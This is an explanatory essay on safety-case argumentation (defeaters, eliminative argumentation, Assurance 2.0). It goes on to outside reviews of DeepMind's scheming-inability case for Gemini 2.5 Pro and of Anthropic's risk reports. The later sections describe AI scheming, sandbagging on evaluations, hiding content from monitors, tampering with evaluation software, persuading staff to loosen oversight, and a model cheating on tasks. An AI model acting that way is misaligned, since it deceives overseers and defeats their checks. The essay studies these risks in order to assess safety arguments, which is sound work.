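A safety case has a top claim, such as "this flight control system is safe". The argument breaks this claim into smaller and smaller claims until each of the smallest rests on evidence or an explicit assumption. Engineers usually draw the result as a tree, so a critic can attach an objection to a specific part of it.

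### Three objections to a keypad

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, a conference paper from 2013, use the example of a medical device with a keypad for entering its settings. Their case has four claims:

- The designers have dealt with entry errors that the keypad's design could cause.
- People are unlikely to press several keys at once by accident.
- The markings on the keys are unambiguous.
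- A single press is unlikely to register twice.

The top claim rests on the other three. The evidence for the claim about markings is a review in which experts found no ambiguities, and logs of trials in which nobody saw a user make a mistake.

If a nurse entered the wrong dose because she misread a key, that would be a rebutting defeater for the claim about the keypad's markings. If the experts reviewed an old version of the keypad, a critic has an undermining defeater, which is a reason to doubt the evidence. If the people in the trials were unlike the device's real users, the critic has an undercutting defeater, because the markings could still confuse patients even if the logs are accurate.

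Only the nurse's mistake is evidence that the markings are ambiguous. Even that doesn't settle whether the top claim is true, because the device might catch the mistake by prompting users to confirm each entry.

Goodenough and colleagues begin most of their defeaters with "unless", as in "Unless the population of users was atypical". This is a bound challenge, like Wilma's question about arsenic, so a reviewer can write it without asserting that the users were atypical.

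### Counting the doubts

Goodenough and colleagues call their approach eliminative argumentation. On their view, we should become more confident in a claim as we eliminate reasons for doubting it, and a successful test matters only because of the doubts it removes. If ten engineers who designed a keypad for patients have used it without a mistake, a hundred more trials with the same engineers won't remove the doubt about whether patients can read it.

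They start with general doubts about a claim and replace them with more specific ones. For the claim about markings they end up with six:

| Reason for doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The experts reviewed a design that isn't the current one | Undermining | Eliminated |
| The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
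| The users in the trials were atypical | Undercutting | Open |
| The conditions of the trials were atypical | Undercutting | Open |

They write their confidence in the claim as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six". This means they have thought of six reasons for doubt and eliminated four. They don't mean it as a fraction or a probability of two thirds.

Somebody can always think of another doubt about a safety case, and Goodenough and colleagues admit that most newcomers find this disturbing. Their approach is to stop when no further doubt seems credible. Reviewers who disagree about where to stop can reopen the list of doubts.

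#### The trouble with the count

The score depends on how people list the doubts. If we split the doubt about too few trials into three, about daytime, evening and night-time trials, and eliminate them all, the score rises from 4|6 to 6|8 although nobody has learned anything new about the keypad. Graydon cites an example from an earlier report by Goodenough's team in which two ways of listing the doubts give 1|2 and 3|4 for the same claim and evidence.

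Goodenough and colleagues reply that the number of remaining doubts matters more than the score. In Graydon's example, one doubt remains on each list. But this number can also depend on the wording. The two open doubts about the keypad would become one if we wrote "the trials were unrepresentative", so it is safer to read the remaining doubts than to count them.

Doubts also differ in importance. Suppose a system has two possible flaws, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.001. Eliminating either doubt gives a score of 1|2, but eliminating the first leaves a risk of 0.001, while eliminating the second leaves a risk of 0.2. Goodenough's team answers that developers shouldn't list trivial doubts. This helps with the 0.001 flaw, but serious doubts can also differ greatly in importance.

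Graydon traces the problem to a change in what the notation means. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used it to rank hypotheses by the tests they had survived. His example was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put food on blue cardboard and varied the cardboard's shape, smell and other features to check that the bees weren't relying on something other than colour to find their way back. Cohen put such tests in order of importance, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis ranked 4 had therefore survived everything that a hypothesis ranked 3 had survived, and more. Repeating a test could not raise a hypothesis's rank.

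Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering of doubts, so a reader can't tell from a score of 4|6 which four of the six have been dismissed. Graydon recommends renaming their measure and warning regulators and developers that its validity is not yet established. The criticism applies only to the measure. A list of doubts with a reason for dismissing each is useful to an assessor even if nobody counts them.

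### How Assurance 2.0 records a doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed another method, Assurance 2.0, in which the main argument is positive and critics attach defeaters to it. They want the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have considered every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Each step must also be deductive, so that the smaller claims together entail the larger one. If they only "strongly suggest" it, Bloomfield and Rushby think something is missing and the gap could hide a safety flaw.

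Many steps in a safety case need a side-claim, which states the condition that makes the step deductive. If an engineer argues that a system is safe because it is safe from each of five hazards, the side-claim is that there are no other hazards. A critic who suspects a sixth can dispute that side-claim.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a new electric light. The electrician argues that the light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK, with the side-claim that nothing else needs considering. A critic objects that this is not enough, because a part that works today could soon fail. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but nobody has yet looked into how long the switch and wiring will last, so the objection is neither confirmed nor refuted.

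The method labels each claim true, false or unsupported. The critic's objection is unsupported, so the side-claim it attacks becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim that the light is OK, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the light. The electrician can then extend his argument to cover the future, or show that the switch and wiring will last.

#### Why a good objection doesn't make the claim false

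If the electrician refutes an objection, his case stands as though nobody had raised it. If he hasn't resolved it, the claim it attacks is unsupported. Even when the critic has proved her objection, the claim is still only unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the objection may call the claim into question without contradicting it.

The same caution applies to claims higher in the tree. Suppose the bulb, switch and wiring claims together entail that the light is OK, and one of them turns out to be false. Concluding that the larger claim is false would be denying the antecedent, a fallacy closely related to the argument from fallacy, so the larger claim is marked unsupported.

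A claim can become false in two ways. One is counter-evidence, such as a failure in a test meant to show that a system works. Bloomfield and colleagues judge evidence by the same ratio of probabilities that the red lamp reduced to 1. The other is an exact defeater, which is the negation of the claim it attacks. If the critic proves that "the light is faulty", for example, the claim that the light is OK is false.

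The effect of an objection depends on the wording of the top claim. If the claim is "the system is safe", calling it "unsupported" means that the developer has more work to do. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out in a footnote that if the claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", outsiders will treat "unsupported" as "false". A reviewer can show that this second claim is wrong without having an opinion about the system.

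#### Answering an objection, or living with it

A developer can attack an objection with another defeater. This reinstates the original claim, as the argument that the lamp was off reinstated the argument that x was red. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against answering "the system is unsafe" with "it is not the case that the system is unsafe", which only repeats the original claim. A useful reply disputes part of the critic's reasoning, as the electrician did when he showed that the bulb was an LED. Developers can keep refuted objections on file so that a later assessor with the same worry can find the answer.

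If the critic is right, the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists options for responding to evidence against a claim. The developer can repair the system before anyone uses it, restrict the claim by ruling out certain conditions of use, show that the reported failure was not a failure, or accept the evidence and have less confidence in the claim.

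Assurance 2.0 lets developers leave a defeater unanswered only if its risk is small. A residual doubt is an unanswered defeater whose risk someone has assessed and accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt significant if its risk, considering both likelihood and consequences, is above a threshold of concern, and developers may not accept a significant doubt. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a program checks software for errors and people have to review its warnings by hand. Ten such warnings might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

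The number of warnings matters because their risks can add up. Suppose the system must have at least a 0.99 probability of being safe, and each warning has a 0.0005 chance of involving a dangerous fault. Ten warnings add at most 0.005 to the probability of a dangerous fault, which is within the limit of 0.01, but a hundred could add up to 0.05, which exceeds it.

Bloomfield and colleagues treat an accepted doubt as false when they check the argument's logic. As with the unchecked gun, this is a decision about how to act, so the critic can agree with it and still think her doubt is a good one.

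### What a reviewer must supply

In an Assurance 2.0 case, a reviewer can raise a doubt by attaching a note to a claim, a step or an item of evidence. The note can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here." She doesn't have to give an argument or suggest what is true instead. Until somebody deals with the note, the claim it concerns is unsupported.

When a reviewer doubts a safety case, somebody has to investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or turn it into a specific defeater with an argument for or against it. The reviewer can do some of this work, but the developer has the burden of proof, so the case stays open if nobody shows whether the doubt is right. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a finished case to have no unrefuted defeaters except those identified as residual risks.

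People have to judge whether the reviewer's objection bears on the part of the case she attached it to, and her one risk is that they find it irrelevant. If she attaches a note to the wiring claim saying that the lampshade is ugly, the note may be true, but it gives nobody a reason to doubt the wiring.

#### Defeater Cards

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting an objection, which they turned into a standard form. The form covers who found the problem and how, which version and component of the system it affects, under what conditions it applies, and how serious and likely it is. It also has space for replies, any remaining risk, and what should prompt another look at the problem.

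In their example, the makers of a small drone claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. A critic writes, "Unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". A card would also record, for instance, the height above which this matters and which drones it affects. An engineer designing a new model three years later could then tell whether the objection still applies.

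Gohar and colleagues want critics to explain their reasons, partly to prevent frivolous challenges and partly because, they argue, nobody can evaluate or rebut a challenge without a stated rationale. But a reviewer who first has to estimate severity and likelihood may keep a vague worry to herself, and some vague worries turn out to be right. It would make sense to let her record the worry straight away and add the rationale and estimates as people investigate it.

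Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two case studies, which they regard as an initial test of feasibility. They haven't yet run a user study, so it is too early to say whether reviewers who use the cards find more problems or make better decisions.

#### Counter-cases

A reviewer with many objections can organise them into a counter-case, which in Assurance 2.0 argues for the negation of the top claim. If the top claim is "the system is safe", the reviewer has to show that the system is unsafe, which is a rival conclusion.

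A reviewer can also write a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify the decision it is meant to support. For the keypad, she might argue that the hospital shouldn't rely on the case because the trials were unrepresentative and the review covered only one of the keypad's two layouts. She would have to support both points, but she wouldn't need to find a patient who had misread a key.

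Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related document, the "metacase", as a case about the case. They say the developer's task is to build a safe system and give good reasons for thinking it safe, while the assessor's is to check that the developer has done so. Assessors don't rebuild the argument, though they may commission their own analyses.

### Objections from language models

Reviewers are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to find objections. Gohar and colleagues cite work in which models propose defeaters and people check them. They also cite work on whether models can help review whole cases. Bloomfield and Rushby have taken part in more limited experiments, in which a model such as ChatGPT translates each claim into a standard form so that a separate program can check the claims for consistency.

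A model can produce doubts much faster than engineers can answer them. This matters in Assurance 2.0, where an uninvestigated doubt makes a claim unsupported. Suppose a model lists 210 objections to a case, of which ten are sound. If each takes an engineer half a day to investigate, the list will take 105 days, including 100 days on unsound objections.

The engineer could ask a second model to sort the objections first. Suppose it keeps 80% of the sound objections and 5% of the others. It will pass on eight sound objections and ten unsound ones, but it will also discard two sound objections, and the engineer won't know which two. Whether the time saved justifies the risk depends on how bad the missed problems could be.

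A model's failure to find any objections, like Bruce's negative phosphorus test, is weak evidence that a safety case is sound unless the model would probably have found a serious flaw if there were one. Developers could measure this by planting flaws in old safety cases and counting how many the model finds, although real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Gohar and colleagues' criteria include recording the background of whoever contributed an objection, human or automated. This helps a reader judge how much a lack of objections in some area means. Readers shouldn't use it to judge whether an objection is good, since a model that is usually wrong can still produce a correct objection, such as that the experts reviewed the wrong keypad.

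### Putting a number on confidence

A decision-maker may want to know how confident to be in a case as a whole, but vague words and numbers can both mislead. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low.

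Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidence in each of the claims below it. Suppose a case rests on 20 pieces of evidence, and we are 0.99 confident in each. Multiplying gives 0.82 for the top claim. Deleting half the evidence raises the result to 0.90, although we now have fewer reasons to believe the claim. The deletion would normally leave a gap in the logic that someone would have to repair, but the calculation doesn't reflect the gap.

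They no longer recommend multiplying in general, because the right formula depends on why a step has several parts. Sometimes every part has to be true, so each one adds a way to be wrong. In other cases the parts are different checks for the same problem. If testing finds 90% of faults and a code review finds 90% of those that testing misses, the two together find 99%, so the second check should make us more confident. Their new method uses different formulas for such cases.

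Graydon and Holloway examined twelve ways of calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods fail because they combine measuring confidence in an argument with checking its logic. In their own approach, they calculate confidence only after people have checked the logic and dealt with the objections, and they use the result mainly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help.

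In February 2025 Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They examined an inability argument, which is an argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing a particular harm. The harm in this case was helping people carry out cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, though trying could improve the case. They also had language models act as a panel of experts who estimate probabilities and revise them after seeing each other's reasons. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong because models with similar training may share the same mistakes.

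### Arguing that a system is not unsafe

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to begin with reasons for thinking that a system is safe and then look for objections. In eliminative argumentation, which has much in common with Assurance 2.0, Goodenough and colleagues begin with reasons for thinking that the system might not be safe and try to eliminate them. In standard logic the two approaches lead to the same conclusion, because "the system is not unsafe" means that it is safe. An engineer using Assurance 2.0 can also argue eliminatively, by attaching "the system is unsafe" to the top claim as an exact defeater and refuting it.

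Van Fraassen's worry about a bad lot applies to eliminative arguments too, because the true problem may not be on the list of doubts. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge this by adding a doubt about the list itself: "unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified". A positive argument has the same weakness, usually in a side-claim that the engineers have found all the hazards.

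The positive approach does have an advantage. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the people who use it to understand almost completely how the system works, and that understanding gives some grounds for thinking that the list of hazards is complete. Someone can go through a list of doubts about a machine without being able to explain why it works. The advantage is much smaller for a system that nobody understands well.

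Writers on safety cases disagree about where objections belong in the finished document. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Shankar's remark that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". Their software can hide or show the developer's selection of doubts, since an assessor may prefer to read the argument without them first. Hawkins and colleagues, whose proposal Graydon describes, put the doubts in a separate confidence argument. It has to show that each step has credible support, that the developers have identified the gaps in their knowledge, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable.

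#### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She thought they should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

The usual example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case largely as paperwork.

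Defenders of safety cases reply that the remedy is structured challenge. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* warns that a case becomes a "paper exercise" if its authors hide its weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby tell developers to raise doubts deliberately and investigate them vigorously, as well as answer those of others. Eliminative argumentation goes further towards what Leveson wanted, because developers who use it can't claim any confidence until they have listed reasons to doubt.

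This reply is reasonable, but there is little evidence yet of how well the remedy works. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the best ways to raise and manage defeaters need further evaluation. Developers who choose their own doubts can choose easy ones, which improves a score such as 4|6. Gohar and colleagues worry that developers could game an audit in this way and make people overconfident. An outside reviewer is less likely to choose easy doubts, since she doesn't need the system to pass.

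A written list of doubts also has to affect what people do. The Nimrod safety case was presented as finished while many of its hazards were still marked as open. Anyone who read the list carefully could have seen that the case was incomplete, even without knowing how the fire would start.

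## Two outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments

Outsiders can check a safety argument before an accident only if the developer lets them see it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published arguments that particular AI models were very unlikely to cause severe harm, and outside reviewers have found significant gaps in those arguments. The people who reviewed DeepMind's argument took no position on whether its model was dangerous. The organisation that reviewed Anthropic's arguments found one inadequate but still accepted its conclusion.

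### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

An AI model is misaligned if it has goals that its developers did not intend, and it schemes if it pursues such goals covertly. In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a safety case meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument that runs roughly as follows:

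1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as good as the most skilled humans at hiding what it is doing ("top human-level stealth").
2. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
4. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

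The conclusion follows from the premises. If the model needs both stealth and awareness to cause severe harm (the first two premises) and lacks at least one of them (the third), then it could not cause severe harm. DeepMind therefore has to show only that Gemini lacks one of the two abilities.

DeepMind supports the first premise by comparing the model with an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. For the second premise, DeepMind cites expert consensus. For the third, it gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model did badly.

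None of this depends on Gemini's goals. The reviewers count that as a strength, because showing that a model is aligned is harder.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of work for one person. Some of them had never worked on a safety case, while Robin Bloomfield is one of the two inventors of Assurance 2.0, the method they used. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the top claim before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

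Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers approached the case by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They did this to find objections, and it did not commit them to believing that the system was unsafe.

They also had to fill gaps that they thought DeepMind should have filled. DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and monitoring software around it. Their model of the whole system has eleven components, and they point out that DeepMind's tests cover only one, the language model.

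DeepMind cites the case in its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers also couldn't tell whether anyone had used it to decide on deployment or whether it was a piece of research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind only meant to illustrate how such an argument might go, the reviewers are right that the case can't justify a deployment, but they are criticising DeepMind for something it may not have attempted. Judging the case by those standards is still useful to anyone who might want to rely on it.

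### The defeaters

The reviewers list about twenty defeaters and note that DeepMind had already raised about half of them. For example, DeepMind had pointed out that a model might act too fast for its overseers, that companies might save money by overseeing models less closely than people, and that the test tasks might be too specific. According to the reviewers, DeepMind considers these problems important but still expects the case to hold in the near future. That amounts to accepting them as residual doubts, but DeepMind does not estimate the risks or explain why they are acceptable.

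Some of the new defeaters challenge the claim that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might still cause such harm if its prompt included the relevant information. A model with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to reduce their oversight. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks both, and its argument establishes only that Gemini lacks at least one.

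Another defeater concerns the wording of the top claim. In its diagram, DeepMind concludes that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The rest of the paper is about harm by scheming, and in the abstract DeepMind says only that the models are "almost certainly incapable" of it. The diagram's wording gives DeepMind much more to prove. DeepMind could remove this objection by narrowing the claim, without new tests.

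A few of the complaints are about format. The reviewers' guidance discourages arguments that depend on an "or", as DeepMind's does, because people often need both halves to be confident enough. This is good advice for engineers, but an argument can depart from it and still be good. The complaint matters here only because there are specific reasons to think that one missing ability might not be enough.

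The listed defeaters are objections to DeepMind's premises or to the step from its test results to its conclusions. None is evidence that Gemini would cause severe harm, so the top claim could be true even if every defeater is correct.

### How much the test results support

The reviewers judged the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if the claims were false. They gave their verdicts in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

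The reviewers found that the results moderately support the narrow claims that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and does not reliably show the situationally aware behavior that the other tasks measure. The results only weakly support the claims DeepMind's argument needs, which are that Gemini lacks the stealth or the awareness that would matter in deployment.

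Two of the five stealth tasks provide most of the support. In one, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion, take it, and remove the traces. In the other, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. A model with excellent stealth should do better on these than Gemini did. A third task involves long-term strategy, so even a stealthy model could fail it through bad planning.

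The reviewers are less consistent about the other two tasks. In one appendix they call the results weak evidence about stealth in particular, because differences in persuasion or time pressure could also explain them. In another they count the same results as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. The second verdict is stronger, and they don't explain the difference.

In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation could also fail because it gives up easily or uses its tools badly.

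The most awkward possibility for DeepMind is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Suppose that, for both the relevant stealth and the relevant awareness, there is a 0.1 chance that Gemini has the ability and the tests missed it. If the two errors are independent, the chance that the tests missed both abilities is only 0.01, which is the benefit of an argument that needs only one inability. But if the errors have a common cause, such as a model that recognises tests and fails them on purpose, the chance could be as high as 0.1.

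The reviewers complain that DeepMind offers no "proof" that sandbagging didn't occur. Taken literally, this asks too much, since no test could rule out sandbagging with certainty. In their appendix, they make the more reasonable complaint that DeepMind took no steps against sandbagging and didn't work out how much it would affect the conclusion.

### Three counter-cases and the word "unjustified"

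Barrett and colleagues organised their main objections into three counter-cases. They argue that DeepMind's use of its evaluations, its reliance on human oversight, and its reliance on "product assurance" alone are all unjustified. Product assurance means checking the finished system but not the process or organisation that produced it. They say that the counter-cases "do not attempt to show that severe harm will occur".

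"Unjustified" is an assertion, so the reviewers have to defend it, just as Austin's critic has to back up "That's not enough." If they mean that DeepMind has not given a good enough reason, they only have to identify what is missing. They need a general argument that also applies to other developers if they mean that nobody could give a good enough reason of this kind.

The counter-case about oversight is mostly of the modest sort. DeepMind doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene, or who can shut the model down. The reviewers add that models differ from employees in important ways. For example, many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once, and together they can produce more work than people can check. DeepMind could answer by describing its oversight and showing that it works.

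The counter-case about evaluations contains six arguments, any one of which is supposed to be enough. Some concern gaps in DeepMind's tests, but a much more ambitious one is that observing a system's behavior can never, on its own, provide the assurance needed where failure could cause severe harm. The reviewers say that such systems typically have to keep the probability of failure to about one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby's arithmetic about aircraft shows why testing alone can't establish a figure like that. But DeepMind could reply that the reviewers borrowed the figure from other industries and haven't shown that it is the right standard for a language model that employees use at work.

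The third counter-case has its own weakness. Its central claim concerns "AI systems capable of causing severe harm" and draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. DeepMind's whole argument is that Gemini isn't capable of causing severe harm, so DeepMind could accept the principle and deny that it applies to Gemini. The reviewers need a broader principle, that developers shouldn't rely on product tests alone when a system might have this capability. This principle is plausible, and the reviewers explain why such tests can go wrong. For instance, developers keep changing a model after testing it, and a model that writes code inside the company might tamper with the software that evaluates it.

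### Do the counter-examples work?

In one place the reviewers argue that a premise is false, rather than just doubting it. DeepMind's employee analogy relies on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A single counter-example would refute that claim, and the reviewers offer two main ones.

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. That is less than half of the $1 billion the reviewers require for severe harm, and they mention no deaths or injuries, so the case doesn't refute the premise under their definition.

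On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The article they cite has "up to £2.3bn" in its headline, so the figure is less certain than they suggest, but the outage very probably passed the $1 billion threshold. It is unclear whether DeepMind would count the outage as severe harm, because in another paper it describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and declines to set a threshold. The reviewers can fairly say that DeepMind should have set one, but their counter-example succeeds only under a definition that they had to supply.

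Both incidents were also accidents. They still contradict the premise if we read it literally, because people under ordinary oversight caused the harm. But DeepMind's argument is about a model that intends to cause harm and has to avoid getting caught, so the natural reading of the premise is that ordinary oversight stops people who try to do serious damage. Accidents don't directly contradict that reading.

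The accidents are still some evidence. If a company's checks let through a disastrous update written by mistake, they would probably let through the same update written on purpose, and the saboteur could call it a mistake afterwards. He would need access and knowledge but not much stealth. However, we hear about CrowdStrike's update because it was the one in a great many that went badly wrong. It doesn't show how easily somebody could choose such a change in advance.

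The reviewers mention a third case, the French bank Société Générale, only in an appendix. In 2008 the bank announced that it had lost about €4.9 billion unwinding unauthorised trades that Jérôme Kerviel had hidden from it. This case fits the premise better, because the loss is far above the reviewers' line and Kerviel was evading oversight. But he used a good deal of concealment, so his case suggests that a model might need less stealth than the very best humans can manage, not that it could do without stealth.

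Together, the examples make it hard to argue that ordinary oversight always prevents severe harm. DeepMind could claim instead that oversight usually prevents it, but then DeepMind couldn't conclude that Gemini "could not" cause severe harm unless it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. This is poor evidence that it has no answer, because the review came out almost a year after the case, which DeepMind had intended to cover only Gemini 2.5 Pro and any immediate successors within four months. The reviewers also say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field.

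### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Unlike DeepMind's reviewers, it could ask the company questions and read unpublished documents. Anthropic described the first report as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose.

That report covered the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk of these models sabotaging something in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and thought that Anthropic's evidence, taken together, was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. The reviewers' main doubt was whether Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals without writing that reasoning down. An earlier draft of the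 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, and METR notes that Anthropic addressed many of the earlier issues in its published report.

The next report covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that this model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was "uncertain" about this. It thought the model could probably recognise some of the tests as artificial, and it knew of bad behaviour that the tests hadn't caught. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had looked for cheating differently each time.

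METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. Anthropic had other arguments, including one about the model's limited ability to carry out complex plans, so doubt about one claim didn't undermine the conclusion. METR added that it was more confident because people had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

During this review, Anthropic made an admission that weakened some evidence of danger and some evidence of safety. It had reported that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

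### The survey of sixteen employees

In May 2026 METR published a review of a different Anthropic argument about Opus 4.6, this one about the risk that a model might automate research and development in a dangerous field. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, so the model was not close to automating AI research, and that AI research is an early indicator for other fields. It concluded that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

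Anthropic couldn't support the first step with its usual tests because its models now scored near the top on most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

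Eleven people chose that answer. Three of the other five thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, the accurate description is that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

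In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) says that Anthropic miscounted a missing response as a negative one, and rates this a significant issue. METR's updated review omits the issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR recommends that readers use the original review.

#### What the survey could show

Even sixteen clear answers of "under 50%" would not have supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. Suppose a model able to automate research would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 has this ability should put the risk at 1 in 50, while someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% should put it at 1 in 20,000. Both would have answered "under 50%". Surveying more people would not help unless the survey offered more answers to choose from.

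The follow-up could also have biased the result, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers suggested more risk. Suppose three of those five and three of the other eleven had misread the question. If Anthropic had checked with all sixteen, three people would have switched in each direction, leaving five worrying answers. Checking with only the five would have left two. METR rates the follow-up as a minor issue. It saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

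METR also considers the wording a minor problem. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff could easily guess from this which answer the company expected.

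METR also doubts that staff can judge accurately how AI affects their work, and it cites its own experiments with programmers. In its best-known trial, from 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. This suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff are a poor substitute for measurement. It doesn't suggest that they underrated Opus 4.6, because the programmers' mistake would lead people to overrate a model.

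Two more objections would apply even to a perfect survey. METR thinks AI research is probably an early indicator for other fields, but it wants Anthropic to argue for this. It also says AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress might become very fast even though humans still chose the direction. Anthropic had ruled out full automation but had not addressed this possibility.

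### Inadequate evidence, correct conclusion

METR concludes that the risk is very low, but that Anthropic's evidence is "inadequate to establish" this. Its conclusion about the risk relies on evidence that Anthropic's report didn't contain. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

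METR rates each claim in three ways. Analytical rigour concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim. Adequacy of information concerns whether the developer explains its evidence clearly. Agreement concerns whether METR thinks there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or anywhere else. These are the main ratings in the updated May review:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
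|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The table fits the pattern of an undercutting defeater. METR accepts the premise in the first row and the conclusion in the third, but it isn't sure that the premise supports the conclusion.

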